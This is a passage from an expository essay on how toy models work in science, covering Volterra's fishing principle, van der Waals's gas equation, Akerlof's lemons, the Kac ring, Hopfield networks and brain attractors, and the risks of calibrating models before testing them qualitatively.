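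Both populations stay constant when x = m/b and y = r/a. If they start anywhere else they rise and fall in an endless cycle, but their averages over a cycle are these same two values. Now let fishing boats remove a fraction h of both populations each year. This lowers r to r − h and raises m to m + h, so the average number of prey goes up and the average number of predators goes down. Take r = 1, a = 0.01, m = 0.5 and b = 0.0005. Without fishing there are on average 1,000 prey and 100 predators. With h = 0.2 there are 1,400 prey and 80 predators. When the boats stop, the change reverses, which is what D'Ancona had noticed. (Market figures show what the boats landed, though, and not what was in the sea.)

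Ecologists call this Volterra's principle, and it still holds when we drop the model's least realistic assumption, that prey can multiply without limit. Suppose the sea has room for only 10,000 prey, so that their growth slows as they approach that number. The growth term r·x becomes r·x(1 − x/10,000). The endless cycles disappear, and both populations settle at steady levels. But fishing still raises the prey from 1,000 to 1,400 and lowers the predators from 90 to 66. So the false assumption produced the permanent cycles but not the effect of fishing. We could find this out without a general theory of ecology, because we only needed to know that no sea holds an unlimited number of fish.

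Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, defend this kind of partial check. Critics of McMullin had complained that scientists rarely work back from a model to a complete description of reality. Luo and Chua agree, and add that nobody has one. In their view, a modeller only has to show that the model is close, in the respects that matter for its purpose, to something more realistic, which may itself be an idealised model.

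One of their examples is the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected both assumptions with two constants, a for the attraction and b for the space:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a universal constant. As a and b shrink to zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide (one mole) in a 25-litre container at 25 °C, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a per cent. In a container a hundredth of that size, the ideal gas law gives about 99 times atmospheric pressure and van der Waals's equation gives about 61. Chemists can therefore use van der Waals's equation to judge when the ideal gas law is accurate enough, even though his equation still treats molecules as featureless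 balls.

Sometimes an assumption can't be relaxed by adjusting a constant. The earliest solutions for black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained a singularity, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry caused the singularity, but they couldn't relax the assumption gradually, because the equations were too hard to solve with even slightly less symmetry. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved, without assuming any symmetry, that once matter has collapsed far enough, some paths through space and time come to an end. A path that ends is not the same as infinite curvature, but Luo and Chua consider the two ideas close enough to justify confidence that singularities don't depend on the symmetry.

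All their examples come from physics, where people usually agree about which of two models is more realistic. The Lotka–Volterra case suggests that the method can also work for an autonomous model, which weakens the claim that McMullin's defence can't be applied to such models. The method doesn't always support the original result. When researchers gave Schelling's residents larger neighbourhoods or more gradual preferences, they found that much of the surprising effect of mild preferences depended on the model's details.

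### Leaving out what makes no difference

Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, thinks many idealisations never need removing because they convey something true. The simplest model of a thin gas assumes that molecules don't collide with each other, although real molecules in a room collide billions of times a second. These collisions make no difference to how pressure depends on volume, and on his reading, modellers convey this by leaving them out. The model then contains the few factors that matter and correctly treats the rest as irrelevant.

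For a model with false assumptions to explain something, the factors it omits must be irrelevant, and for many toy models nobody has shown that they are. Schelling's model of segregation leaves out income and assumes that all residents know the colour of all their neighbours. Reutlinger and colleagues see no reason to accept, without further argument, that neither affects segregation. Batterman and Rice emphasise that physicists can use renormalisation to show which details of a magnet are irrelevant to its behaviour near its critical point. Nobody has a comparable procedure for showing which details of a city are irrelevant to segregation.

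It also matters what we are trying to explain. Crowding among prey doesn't affect Volterra's principle, but it determines whether the populations cycle for ever. The model also implies that extra food for the prey ends up as extra predators. In the example above without crowding, raising r from 1 to 1.5 increases the predators from 100 to 150 and leaves the average number of prey at 1,000. Wikipedia's *Lotka–Volterra equations* compares this with adding iron to the sea to make plankton absorb carbon. The plankton bloom briefly, small fish and other animals eat them, and the lasting effect is mainly a denser population of predators.

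Wikipedia adds that the result carries over to more elaborate models, but it doesn't carry over to all of them. If predators also compete with one another, each additional predator makes survival harder for the others, so it takes more prey to sustain them. The equilibrium number of prey is then (m + c·y)/b, where c is the strength of the competition, so extra food increases both populations. Competition between predators therefore matters for predicting how much plankton will remain.

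### Isolating a tendency

Nancy Cartwright and Andreas Hüttemann think an idealised model can truthfully describe a *disposition*, meaning what a system would do if nothing interfered. A feather has a disposition to accelerate downwards at 9.8 metres per second per second, even though air resistance prevents it from doing so. We can combine the effects of gravity and air resistance because we know how forces add up.

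On this reading, Schelling's model describes the tendency of cities to segregate when residents have mild preferences. Reutlinger and colleagues reply that we have no rule for combining this tendency with the effects of income, discrimination and everything else that separates people. Without one, we can't tell how much of the segregation in a real city comes from this tendency, which could account for most of it or none.

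James Nguyen thinks this is too pessimistic. In *It's not a game* (2019), he argues that a model can be accurate without resembling its target, as long as people interpret it correctly. A metro map shows straight lines and evenly spaced stations. A passenger who takes it for a scale drawing will badly misjudge walking distances, but one who knows how to read it will get the order of the stations right. Nguyen would say that a toy model also needs a key, to translate its results into claims about the target. On the board, counters with a low threshold separate. The corresponding claim about a city is only that it is *susceptible* to segregation if its residents have mild preferences about their neighbours. That can be true even if something else prevents the segregation.

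Another of his examples is the market for lemons, American slang for bad cars, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car should then be sold, but only the owner knows how good the car is.

At a price of $8,000, owners who value their cars at more than that stay out of the market. The cars on offer are worth $4,000 on average to their owners and $6,000 to buyers, so nobody will pay $8,000. At $6,000, more owners of good cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only $4,500 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer, so buyers won't pay p. No cars are sold, although every possible sale would have made both sides better off.

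Real used-car markets haven't vanished. The total collapse in the example depends on the assumption that the worst cars are worthless. If values run from $2,000 to $10,000 instead, the market settles at a price of $6,000. The cars on offer are then worth $4,000 on average to their owners and $6,000 to buyers, and the better half of the cars stay with their owners. With Nguyen's key, the claim about real markets is that hidden quality makes them susceptible to losing their better goods. This claim is less precise than the arithmetic but applies to many more markets, and Nguyen describes toy models as differing from complicated ones in this way, by giving up precision for generality. This also fits Akerlof's view of the paper. In *George A. Akerlof*, an essay on the Nobel Prize website, he places it among the early examples of a style in which economists build a model around the salient features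 of one special problem instead of always starting from perfect competition.

Nguyen also suggests that such models plausibly give how-actually explanations. Philippe Verreault-Julien, a philosopher of science, disagrees. He accepts that mild preferences have the power to segregate a city, but a power can be real without having caused the result. Suppose someone smashes a well-padded box hard enough to destroy both the padding and the fragile mug inside. We wouldn't say the mug broke because it was fragile. To test whether mild preferences explain segregation, Verreault-Julien asks whether a city would still have segregated without them. He thinks the evidence on strong preferences and housing discrimination indicates that it would. So in his view, Schelling's model describes a real disposition but gives only a how-possibly explanation.

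His test is a little too strict. If two people each throw a stone at a window and the first stone breaks it, that stone was the cause, even though the second would have broken the window anyway. Likewise, preferences may have helped divide Chicago even if discrimination alone would have been enough. But we can't credit preferences with the result merely because they were capable of producing it, so Nguyen's step from a true susceptibility to an actual explanation still fails.

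Economists have more evidence on lemons. *Durables and Lemons* uses Danish registers that link car ownership to income and wealth, and estimates a "lemons penalty", the gap between a car's sale price and the average value of such cars in the population. The penalty is 12 per cent of the price in the first year of ownership and declines sharply after that. We would expect this pattern from Akerlof's mechanism, because someone who sells a car after six months may well have discovered a fault, whereas someone who sells after eight years probably just wants a newer one.

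The figure comes from fitting an economic model that already includes hidden quality, so it measures how strong the mechanism would have to be to fit the data and is not an entirely independent test of whether the mechanism operates. People also resell cars quickly for reasons unrelated to hidden quality, such as having bought the wrong size. Still, this kind of evidence can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one, and Akerlof's algebra could not have supplied it.

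### Does the Kac ring represent anything?

Luczak denies that a toy model is always about something, which everyone else in the argument so far assumes. His main example is the Kac ring, a ring of balls that each move one place at every time step and change colour when they pass a marker. The mathematician Mark Kac devised it in the 1950s to clear up an old dispute about heat.

*Boltzmann's Dilemma* (Gottwald and Oliver, 2009) recounts two objections to a law Ludwig Boltzmann derived in 1872, by which a gas can only move towards equilibrium. Josef Loschmidt argued that the mechanics of molecules works equally well backwards, so reversing every velocity would make the gas retrace its steps away from equilibrium. Ernst Zermelo later argued that a closed mechanical system must eventually return almost exactly to its initial state. Both objections made it seem that reversible laws could never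 produce one-way behaviour.

Kac's ring makes both the behaviour and the objections easy to calculate. Start with 1,000 white balls and put markers at random on a tenth of the sites. At the first tick about 100 balls turn black, which reduces the surplus of white over black from 1,000 to 800. At the second, about 90 white balls turn black and about 10 black balls turn white again, and the surplus falls to 640. If μ is the fraction of sites with markers, each tick multiplies the surplus by 1 − 2μ, so

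surplus after t ticks = (1 − 2μ)ᵗ × initial surplus.

With μ = 0.1, the surplus after ten ticks is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its initial value. The ring, which started all white, now has roughly 554 white balls and 446 black ones, and it looks grey from a distance.

The formula is wrong in the long run. After 1,000 ticks every ball is back where it started and has passed every marker once. If there are 100 markers, each ball has changed colour 100 times, an even number, so the whole ring is white again. If there are 101, the whole ring is black, and it turns white after another 1,000 ticks. A ring of N sites therefore returns exactly to its initial state within 2N ticks. For tick 1,000 the formula gives a surplus of about 10⁻⁹⁷ of the original, but the true surplus is either equal to the original or its exact opposite.

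The error comes from assuming that, at every tick, a tenth of the balls of each colour are about to pass a marker. This corresponds to Boltzmann's hypothesis of *molecular chaos*, which says that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated just before they collide. The assumption can't be strictly true of the ring, because a ball's colour depends on the markers it has already passed. In the ring's version of Loschmidt's objection, we reverse the motion, and each ball meets those same markers again in the opposite order. Colour and markers are then perfectly correlated, and the grey ring turns white.

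The formula works because, as Gottwald and Oliver show, it gives the exact average over all random placements of the markers, for any number of ticks up to N. Individual rings scatter around that average, but proportionally less as the ring gets larger. By their equation for the spread, a ring of 1,000 white balls has a surplus after ten ticks of about 107, give or take 65, and a ring of a million has a surplus of about 107,400, give or take 2,100. A gas has vastly more molecules, so the scatter would be invisible and the return would take too long for anyone to see.

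A few rings never settle at grey, however large they are. Jebeile (2020), in *The Kac Ring or the Art of Making Idealisations*, mentions an arrangement with a marker at every second site. Every ball then passes one marker every two ticks, so the ring goes from white to black and back again every four ticks. Such arrangements are extremely rare among all the ways of placing the markers.

In *Talk about toy models*, Luczak says the ring is useful because people can use it to practise techniques, clarify ideas and test whether two concepts are compatible. He argues that the ring does not have to represent a gas for any of these uses. In his view, a model represents something only if the person using it intends it to, and someone checking whether reversibility is compatible with one-way behaviour does not need to intend that.

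Jebeile disagrees, arguing that every false feature of the ring represents something in a gas. The colour of a ball represents a molecule's velocity, the markers represent collisions, and the greyness of the whole ring represents entropy. McMullin's defence does not help here, because replacing these features with realistic ones would only lead back to Boltzmann's gas and the difficulties Kac wanted to avoid. But she also suspects that the dispute may be "merely terminological", since Luczak accepts that the ring instantiates properties that real systems share.

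Scientists disagree about whether the ring explains why real processes run one way. According to Jebeile, they argue about whether molecular chaos explains anything or just puts in the direction of time by hand, and about why real processes start from states as unlikely as an all-white ring. They don't object to the crude balls and markers. *Irreversibility and randomness*, by Dekkers and Landsman, uses the ring among other models to define molecular chaos exactly in terms of random trajectories. *Dynamics of the Kac Ring Model with switching scatterers*, by Bunimovich, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), studies a version whose markers switch.

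### Credible worlds and impossible stories

The economist Robert Sugden proposed in 2000 that we judge toy models roughly as we judge realistic novels. The characters in a novel never existed, but we can tell whether people like them might have behaved as they do in such circumstances. Sugden thinks Akerlof's market and Schelling's checkerboard are credible worlds in this sense, so what happens in them could happen in reality. He also thinks we can draw conclusions about real cities from the imaginary ones, much as someone who has studied segregation in seven cities draws conclusions about an eighth.

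Till Grüne-Yanoff makes the more modest claim that a toy model can teach us something by refuting a belief that some outcome is impossible or some cause is necessary. Schelling's 1971 model gave people who thought segregation required strong prejudice a reason to reconsider. The Kac ring is an even better example because it directly counters objections that Loschmidt and Zermelo actually raised. The ring is reversible and returns to its starting state, yet it still drifts towards grey.

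Roberto Fumagalli denied in 2016 that we can learn about the real world from models that lack any established resemblance to it. He complained that defenders of such models never say which property lets us learn from them. For the Kac ring, that property is reversibility, because the objections were about reversible systems in general. The question is harder to answer for Schelling's model. A board of counters can refute the claim that segregation *logically* requires strong prejudice, but that claim is not about people. To refute the belief that real people would never separate without strong prejudice, the counters must be enough like people, so we still have to say which of their properties lets us learn about people.

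Sugden could answer that credibility fills the gap. In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Ylwa Sjölin Wirling points out that people find impossible stories credible too. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police use people who can see the future to arrest murderers before they kill. The events follow sensibly from this premise, though it may well be impossible. Sjölin Wirling also mentions an early science-fiction story in which a huge generator disturbs the ether, the substance that physicists once believed carried light. Readers who hadn't heard that physicists had abandoned the ether had no reason to find the story incredible.

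Defenders of credibility can respond in two ways, and she finds both incomplete. They can say that models are credible in some special sense that doesn't apply to stories. But then the comparison with novels no longer helps us understand what credibility is, or why we should be good at recognising it. Or they can say that only a well-informed person's judgement counts, but then they have to specify what that person must know. Someone who knew the laws of nature could see what is wrong with the story about the ether, but those laws are little help in judging Schelling's model. Nobody doubted that the laws of physics permit tolerant people to live apart. The interesting question was whether this could happen given how people and cities work, and we have few reliable laws about that.

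This seems right, and it is a problem for Grüne-Yanoff's position as well as Sugden's. It is less of a problem for the Lotka–Volterra model, because biologists can identify the assumptions no animal could satisfy and then check what happens without them. These questions are the subject of *Modeling the Possible* (2025), whose editors include Grüne-Yanoff and Sjölin Wirling.

### Disagreements about words and about evidence

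Luczak and Jebeile agree about how Kac's ring behaves and what he used it for, but differ over whether to call that "representing". No observation seems likely to change either's mind, which suggests that they disagree about words.

Much of the disagreement over Schelling's model is of the same kind. Reutlinger and colleagues, Nguyen and Verreault-Julien could all accept that mild preferences can segregate a city. They disagree about how much someone must establish before using the word "explains". But we need evidence, rather than a theory of representation, to determine whether mild preferences actually contributed to segregation in Chicago, and how much.

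Fumagalli and Grüne-Yanoff disagree partly about whether giving up a false belief about what is possible counts as learning about the world. Their dispute is also partly historical, because a model can't correct a belief that nobody held. We can check letters and articles from the time to see whether social scientists before 1971 thought that segregation required strong prejudice. Sjölin Wirling raises a different challenge by asking for a method of finding out what is possible in economics or biology, which her opponents haven't yet produced.

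Whether hidden faults cause the price penalty on nearly new cars is a question of evidence, unlike whether Akerlof's market for lemons is possible. Suppose a government made every car's full repair history public. If hidden faults cause the penalty, it should shrink. If it stayed at 12 per cent, economists would need another explanation, though Akerlof's market would still be possible.

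## How do toy models prompt new ideas and experiments?

Akerlof's market for lemons, a toy model, prompted the idea of using public repair histories to test for hidden faults. Bouchaud thinks much of the value of toy models lies in prompting ideas like this, and calls such a model "a catalyst for the imagination, a crutch for thought". The model supplies a story about how a phenomenon could come about, which suggests observations or experiments that can test the proposed mechanism. If the mechanism passes these tests, researchers can add realistic detail until the model is useful in practice.

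This is partly a claim about history, so we can check it against cases. One of Bouchaud's own examples is the Hopfield network.

### A network that remembers

A computer usually finds a stored item by its address, but a person can recall a whole song from a few notes. John Hopfield, a physicist who had moved into biology, asked in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) whether this ability could arise collectively from many simple neurons, as magnetism arises from many atoms. He wanted a memory that could find a full bibliographic reference from one author's name and the date, even with the name misspelt.

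In his network, every neuron is a unit s that is either +1 (firing) or −1 (silent). Each pair of units i and j has a connection with a weight wᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions. At random moments, a unit adds up its input,

hᵢ = the sum of wᵢⱼsⱼ over all other units j,

and becomes +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but noted that +1 and −1 double the amount the network can store.)

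To store a pattern p, we set wᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ. The weight is then positive between units that have the same value in the pattern and negative between units that differ. To store several patterns, we add up their weights. This is a version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are repeatedly active together.

The network also has an energy,

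E = −(the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs).

Suppose a network of four units stores the pattern (+,+,−,−). The weights are +1 between the first two units and between the last two, and −1 for the other four pairs. In the stored pattern, each of the six pairs contributes −1 to the energy, so E = −6. Flipping the first unit changes the state to (−,+,−,−). The three pairs that include the first unit now contribute +1 each, the other three still contribute −1 each, and E = 0.

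When the first unit updates, its input is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3. This is positive, so the unit returns to +1, which restores the whole pattern and brings the energy back to −6. Any other unit would have kept its value if it had updated first.

An update can never raise the energy. The terms of E that involve unit i add up to −sᵢhᵢ, and the update rule gives sᵢ the same sign as hᵢ, so every flip lowers E by twice the size of hᵢ. We can picture the possible states as a landscape with the stored patterns at the bottoms of valleys. A damaged pattern lies on a slope, and the network moves downhill from there until it comes to rest. A resting state that a system returns to after a small disturbance is called an *attractor*.

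The reversed pattern (−,−,+,+) also has an energy of −6, although nobody stored it. Starting from (−,−,−,−), which is the stored pattern with its first two units flipped, the network ends in the stored pattern if one of those two units updates first, and in the reversed pattern otherwise.

### How much it can hold

Patterns stored together interfere with each other. Suppose a network of 100 units holds ten random patterns and is in one of them. The other 99 units pull each unit towards its correct value with a total strength of 99. The nine other patterns add 891 terms of random sign, which mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 30, so they rarely flip a unit. With 30 patterns the interference is typically about 54, and about three of the 100 units flip to the wrong value. Each flip weakens the pull on the remaining units, so more may flip.

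In large networks the breakdown is abrupt. The limit is about 0.138 patterns per neuron, or 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) gives the standard result that the network remembers nearly all the patterns below this limit and forgets nearly all of them above it. Going over the limit therefore makes the network lose its old memories too. *High-Capacity Quantum Associative Memories* (2015) describes an earlier change at about 0.051 patterns per neuron. Beyond that point the deepest valleys are meaningless mixtures of the stored patterns, though the patterns keep valleys of their own until the load passes 0.138.

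The figure applies to large networks and allows a few wrong units in each recalled pattern. *High-capacity associative memory in a quantum-optical spin glass* (2025) used a stricter test, in which a small network had to restore every stored pattern perfectly after a single flip. Under this test, the average capacity for N units was about 2.13 + 0.10N patterns, or roughly 12 for 100 units.

Hopfield's simulations also suggested ideas about memory that he had not built into the network. When he overloaded a network of 100 units with 500 patterns, it could recall none of them. But it changed more slowly at first when started from a stored pattern than from a new one, so its initial speed still usually showed whether a pattern was familiar. When he limited each weight to whole numbers between −3 and +3, new patterns gradually erased old ones, and the network kept only its recent memories. He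 also tried to make the network recall sequences, but could not get it to step through more than four patterns in order.

### What physicists and neuroscientists did with it

The energy formula is the Ising model's, except that every pair has its own strength and sign. Physicists already knew such systems as *spin glasses*, magnets in which the forces on an atom pull in conflicting directions. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky applied the mathematics of spin glasses to Hopfield's network and calculated the limit of 0.138. Hopfield had put it at about 0.15, using simulations and a rough estimate of the interference.

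Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues modified the model by making the updates partly random and adding hidden units that don't belong to the stored pattern. Their network, the Boltzmann machine, learns which patterns are likely and can produce new ones. Later learning rules removed the limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes a rule that lets a network store as many patterns as it has neurons, and mentions more recent networks that hold far more.

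Many neuroscientists were less impressed. A real neuron does not simply switch between on and off, and it can connect to another neuron without a connection of equal strength, or any connection, coming back. A real neuron also generally either excites or inhibits the cells it connects to, whereas Hopfield's units do both. In the cortex, only a small fraction of neurons fire strongly at any moment, but with the simple storage rule, the number of patterns the network can store keeps growing with its size only if about half the units are on.

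Hopfield had anticipated some of these complaints. When he ran the network with only one-way connections, it made more errors but its memories were still stable. He calculated that the ratio of signal to interference fell by a factor of √2, which halves the number of patterns the network can hold at a given error rate. Replacing every weight with its sign reduced the capacity by about a third. Hopfield's second paper, *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons* (1984), replaced the on-off units with ones that respond smoothly to their input. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) credits this work with showing that the memory was not an artefact of the crude units. Theorists later adapted the storage rule to patterns with few active units.

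These tests of robustness could show only that a somewhat less crude network would also store and recall memories. Experiments were needed to find out whether brains use attractors.

### Looking for attractors in animal brains

If memories are attractors, a group of neurons should keep up a pattern of activity after the stimulus that started it has gone. Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander had already seen such persistent activity in monkeys in 1971, so the discovery did not come from the model. In 1988 Yasushi Miyashita reported that, in monkeys trained to remember coloured patterns over a 16-second delay, some neurons in the temporal lobe kept firing throughout the delay. Each responded to only a few of about 100 patterns. Those few often looked nothing alike, but had followed one another during training. In 1993 Amit and two colleagues reproduced this effect in a Hopfield-type network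 by adding to the weights a small term that linked each pattern to the next.

A network with two attractors should also respond to an ambiguous input by settling on one memory or the other. In 2005 Tom Wills and colleagues tested this in rats by recording *place cells*, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The rats first learned a square enclosure and a circular one made of different materials, and their place cells formed a separate map for each. The researchers then put the rats in enclosures of intermediate shape. As the shape changed step by step between square and circle, the cells switched maps abruptly and nearly all together.

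In the same year, Jill Leutgeb and colleagues changed a square enclosure into a circle in a similar way and found that the map changed gradually, with different cells changing at different points. The rats in the two studies had learned the shapes under different conditions, and later work suggested that this matters. If so, the hippocampus, where place cells are found, can produce attractors but does not always do so.

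In 2011, Karel Jezek and colleagues trained rats in two environments that differed in their lighting, then suddenly switched the lights while a rat was in the box. For a short time, the rat's place cells flickered between their maps of the two environments, often switching from one cycle of the brain's theta rhythm to the next, about an eighth of a second later. Blends of the two maps were uncommon, especially towards the end of a cycle.

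The most direct test is to push the activity out of its valley and see where it goes. In 2019 Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues did this by using light to disturb neurons in the frontal cortex of mice while they were remembering whether to lick left or right. Afterwards the activity usually returned to the state it had been heading for, but sometimes it went to the other one, and the mouse then tended to lick on the wrong side.

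This is good evidence for attractors, but weaker evidence for Hopfield's network in particular. At least the experiments on place cells were designed with attractor models in mind. But the experimenters recorded activity and did not measure the connections, so they could not tell whether anything like his storage rule had produced the stable states. The mice also had only two states to choose from, far fewer than a memory would need.

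Some of the clearest attractors are continuous, more like a circular trough than a set of separate valleys. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a patch of activity in a ring-shaped part of the fruit fly's brain that turns with the fly's heading and persists in the dark. In 2022 Richard Gardner and colleagues recorded hundreds of *grid cells*, which help rats keep track of their position, and found that the joint activity of each group stayed on a doughnut-shaped surface, even during sleep. The idea of continuous attractors owes at least as much to other models as to Hopfield's.

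In October 2024 Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) cites work that enables "machine learning with artificial neural networks", so the prize doesn't endorse the model as an account of the brain. According to the Nobel Committee for Physics, the Boltzmann machine was of limited practical use at first, but a simpler version helped researchers train networks with many layers in the 2000s. Other methods later replaced that version.

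### How modellers describe their imagination

Historical records show what researchers did with a model, but not much about how it helped them think. For *Inseparable Bedfellows* (2023), the philosophers Salis and Leng interviewed six economic modellers, who had volunteered through European universities. The modellers first described the models they were working on, then answered questions about how they built and used them. Salis and Leng recorded and transcribed the sessions and looked for recurring themes.

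Few of the modellers described imagination as seeing pictures. One, who works on investment, recalled thinking, when colleagues presented circles and arrows as a model, "That's no model, where are your equations?" Sometimes the mathematics came first. An equation would contain something infinite, and the modeller then had to work out what infinity could mean in an economy. Another modeller imagined British banks as units that merge or fail at random, with no good or bad managers. If such a model reproduces the changes in the size of the banking sector, the talent of famous bankers may not be needed to explain them.

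Salis and Leng conclude that imagination in modelling resembles a game of make-believe with strict rules, which come from economic theory, mathematics, data and sometimes expert opinion. When a result didn't fit the data, several of the modellers changed an assumption, so they were constantly revising the imagined world.

The study is a useful description of practice but weak evidence for Bouchaud's claim. It had only six volunteers, and the researchers began with the hypothesis that imagination is crucial and asked about it directly. Even then, the modeller of bank mergers said that building models required imagination but was unsure whether imagination had any special role. Salis and Leng also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether toy models stimulate the imagination more than calibrated ones do.

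In *What if?*, Mary Morgan (2014), a historian and philosopher of economics, looks at the questions economists ask of a model. She argues that a model's equations or diagrams determine which changes economists can make to it, and that they use their knowledge of the economy to decide which of those changes are worth trying. The answers are true only of the model. To apply them to the world, an economist needs a key, much as Nguyen says, but Morgan adds that the key often doesn't exist yet and that making it can take decades of research.

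Her best example is the supply and demand diagram, in which one curve shows how much sellers offer at each price and another shows how much buyers want. In the late nineteenth century Alfred Marshall used it to ask what would happen if demand rose or the government taxed a good. The historian John Clapham complained in 1922 that such curves were like empty boxes, because nobody could say which real industries belonged in them.

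Attempts to fill the boxes led to a new problem. Suppose sellers offer as many units as the price in pounds, and buyers want 10 minus the price. The market settles at 5 units at £5 each. If buyers then want 12 minus the price, it moves to 6 units at £6 each. Both points lie on the supply curve, so an economist who plots them has measured supply. If only supply had shifted, the points would lie on the demand curve, and if both had shifted, they might lie on neither. Philip Wright drew these three cases in 1929. Working out which relationship a set of data reflects is now called the identification problem, and econometricians still work on it.

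The diagram also prompted experiments. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin gave students cards that made them buyers or sellers and set the worst price each could accept, then let them trade. The results did not quite match the point where the curves cross. Vernon Smith later found that results did match under different trading rules, such as having traders call out their offers over several rounds. Economists eventually used what they learned about trading rules to design real markets. This is close to the process Bouchaud describes, except that the experimenters began by building a market to match the model.

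Sometimes a defect in a model prompts new ideas. As a student, Bill Phillips noticed that the supply and demand diagram did not distinguish a stock of goods from a flow of goods per week. He redrew it as plumbing, with tanks for stocks and pipes for flows. In 1949 he and his friend Walter Newlyn built a machine over five feet tall in which coloured water stood for money moving round a national economy. Users could change taxes or spending and watch the effect on income spread with a delay. They could also connect two machines to represent two countries trading with each other.

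### Toy brains and toy minds

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether such simple models are worth their time. In *Milking a spherical cow*, Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024) note that their field has understandably preferred models grounded in data. *Not playing around*, a December 2025 essay in The Transmitter, responds to researchers who dismiss toy models as too simple for the brain. It argues, among other things, that a method that fails on a network we fully understand is unlikely to work on one we don't.

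Neuroscientists often silence one neuron at a time to find out what it does. If two neurons can each do the same job, silencing either one alone has no effect, and both look useless. Researchers showed that silencing one part at a time is misleading even in a network with a single hidden neuron. They proposed silencing parts in different combinations, and later applied the method to a network with 56 billion parameters. According to the essay, however, some phenomena appear only in large networks, and toy models would struggle with natural behaviour.

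Toy models face stronger doubts in research on consciousness. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, lists several. Many researchers think consciousness needs complexity, which a toy model lacks by design. If we can predict everything a small network does from its rules, consciousness seems to play no role in its behaviour. And nobody can check whether the network is conscious.

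Larissa Albantakis replies that the purpose is to test theories, not to build a conscious machine. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among specialised parts. Critics point out that two neurons connected to a tiny central loop meet this description. Supporters of the theory generally don't accept that such a network is conscious, so they have to say what is missing. Albantakis argues that requiring a minimum size would be arbitrary unless the requirement also explained something.

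She also argues that toy models suggest experiments on people, who can report what they experience. Integrated information theory, which she has helped to develop, ties consciousness to how far a system's parts affect one another as an indivisible whole. Oddly, the theory implies that neurons that are silent but able to fire can contribute to an experience, which networks of three to six units illustrate. Researchers are now testing this implication.

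The example supports Bouchaud's claim only in part, because the prediction comes from the theory and the toy model makes it easy to see. Albantakis acknowledges that researchers who use the theory rely on tiny networks partly out of necessity. Six on-off units have 64 possible states, but the 302 neurons of a roundworm, treated the same way, would have about 10⁹¹. A full calculation must also consider more than these states. The frequent use of toy models in this field is therefore poor evidence that they are unusually good at prompting new ideas.

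### Would the ideas have come anyway?

Bouchaud supports his claim with models that, in his words, "have become paradigmatic". Besides Hopfield's, they include May's ecosystem model and Derrida's random energy model, each of which helped to start a field of research. But scientists forget the models that led to nothing. If they had published 5,000 toy models and only one in 50 had led to further research, there would still be 100 successes to choose from. Morgan's examples have the same weakness, since historians seldom write about a diagram that nobody used.

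Bouchaud also mentions that Hopfield's paper had more than 26,000 citations by 2023, which is a measure of its influence. An engineer who cites it for a way of storing images isn't confirming anything about neurons, and a critic's citation counts as much as a supporter's. One of Salis and Leng's modellers, who builds tools for managing financial risk, said that "adoption is the best validation". This is reasonable for a tool, but a false account of how memory works could also be widely adopted.

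It is also unclear how much would have been different without Hopfield. Bouchaud is generous in saying that the paper founded computational neuroscience, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of on-off neurons in 1943, and the Nobel Committee for Physics lists several earlier networks inspired by magnets. Shun-ichi Amari published a network very similar to Hopfield's in 1972, and William Little published another in 1974, but neither had nearly as much effect. Hopfield's version had an energy that physicists recognised, and it appeared just as they were learning to analyse spin glasses. So whether a model prompts new work seems to depend on its readers as well as its assumptions.

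To test the claim fairly, someone would have to choose toy models without regard to which became famous, for instance by taking every one published in certain journals in 1982, and compare them with calibrated models of similar phenomena by researchers of similar standing. For each model, they would count the experiments designed because of it, leaving out those, like Fuster and Alexander's, that came first or would probably have happened anyway. An experiment should count only if its result could have contradicted the model, and years spent on dead ends should count against the model. The study would also have to cover several decades, since 23 years passed between Hopfield's paper and the experiment with the square and circular enclosures.

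## Why test a mechanism qualitatively before fitting it to data?

The experiments on attractors began with rough questions. Tom Wills and his colleagues wanted to know whether a rat's place cells would switch maps abruptly or gradually, and they didn't need to predict exactly which enclosure shape would trigger the switch. Bouchaud likewise recommends first checking that any new mechanism produces the right kind of behaviour and only then fitting numbers, even if the first step makes researchers drop the idea.

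His reason is that a modeller can tune a calibrated model's free parameters to fit the data even if the mechanism is wrong. The errors then tend to appear in conditions the data didn't cover, such as a crisis, when people may need the model most.

A growing population shows how this can happen. Suppose an ecologist starts with 10 individuals that multiply at a rate of 0.2 per day, and considers two models:

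unlimited growth: N = 10 × exp(0.2t)

growth capped at 10,000: N = 10,000 / (1 + 999 × exp(−0.2t)).

On day 10, the model with unlimited growth gives 73.9 individuals and the model with a population cap gives 73.4. If the cap is real but an ecologist fits the unlimited model, the estimated growth rate is 0.1994 instead of 0.2, and the fit looks excellent. By day 50, the unlimited model gives about 220,000 individuals and the capped model about 9,600.

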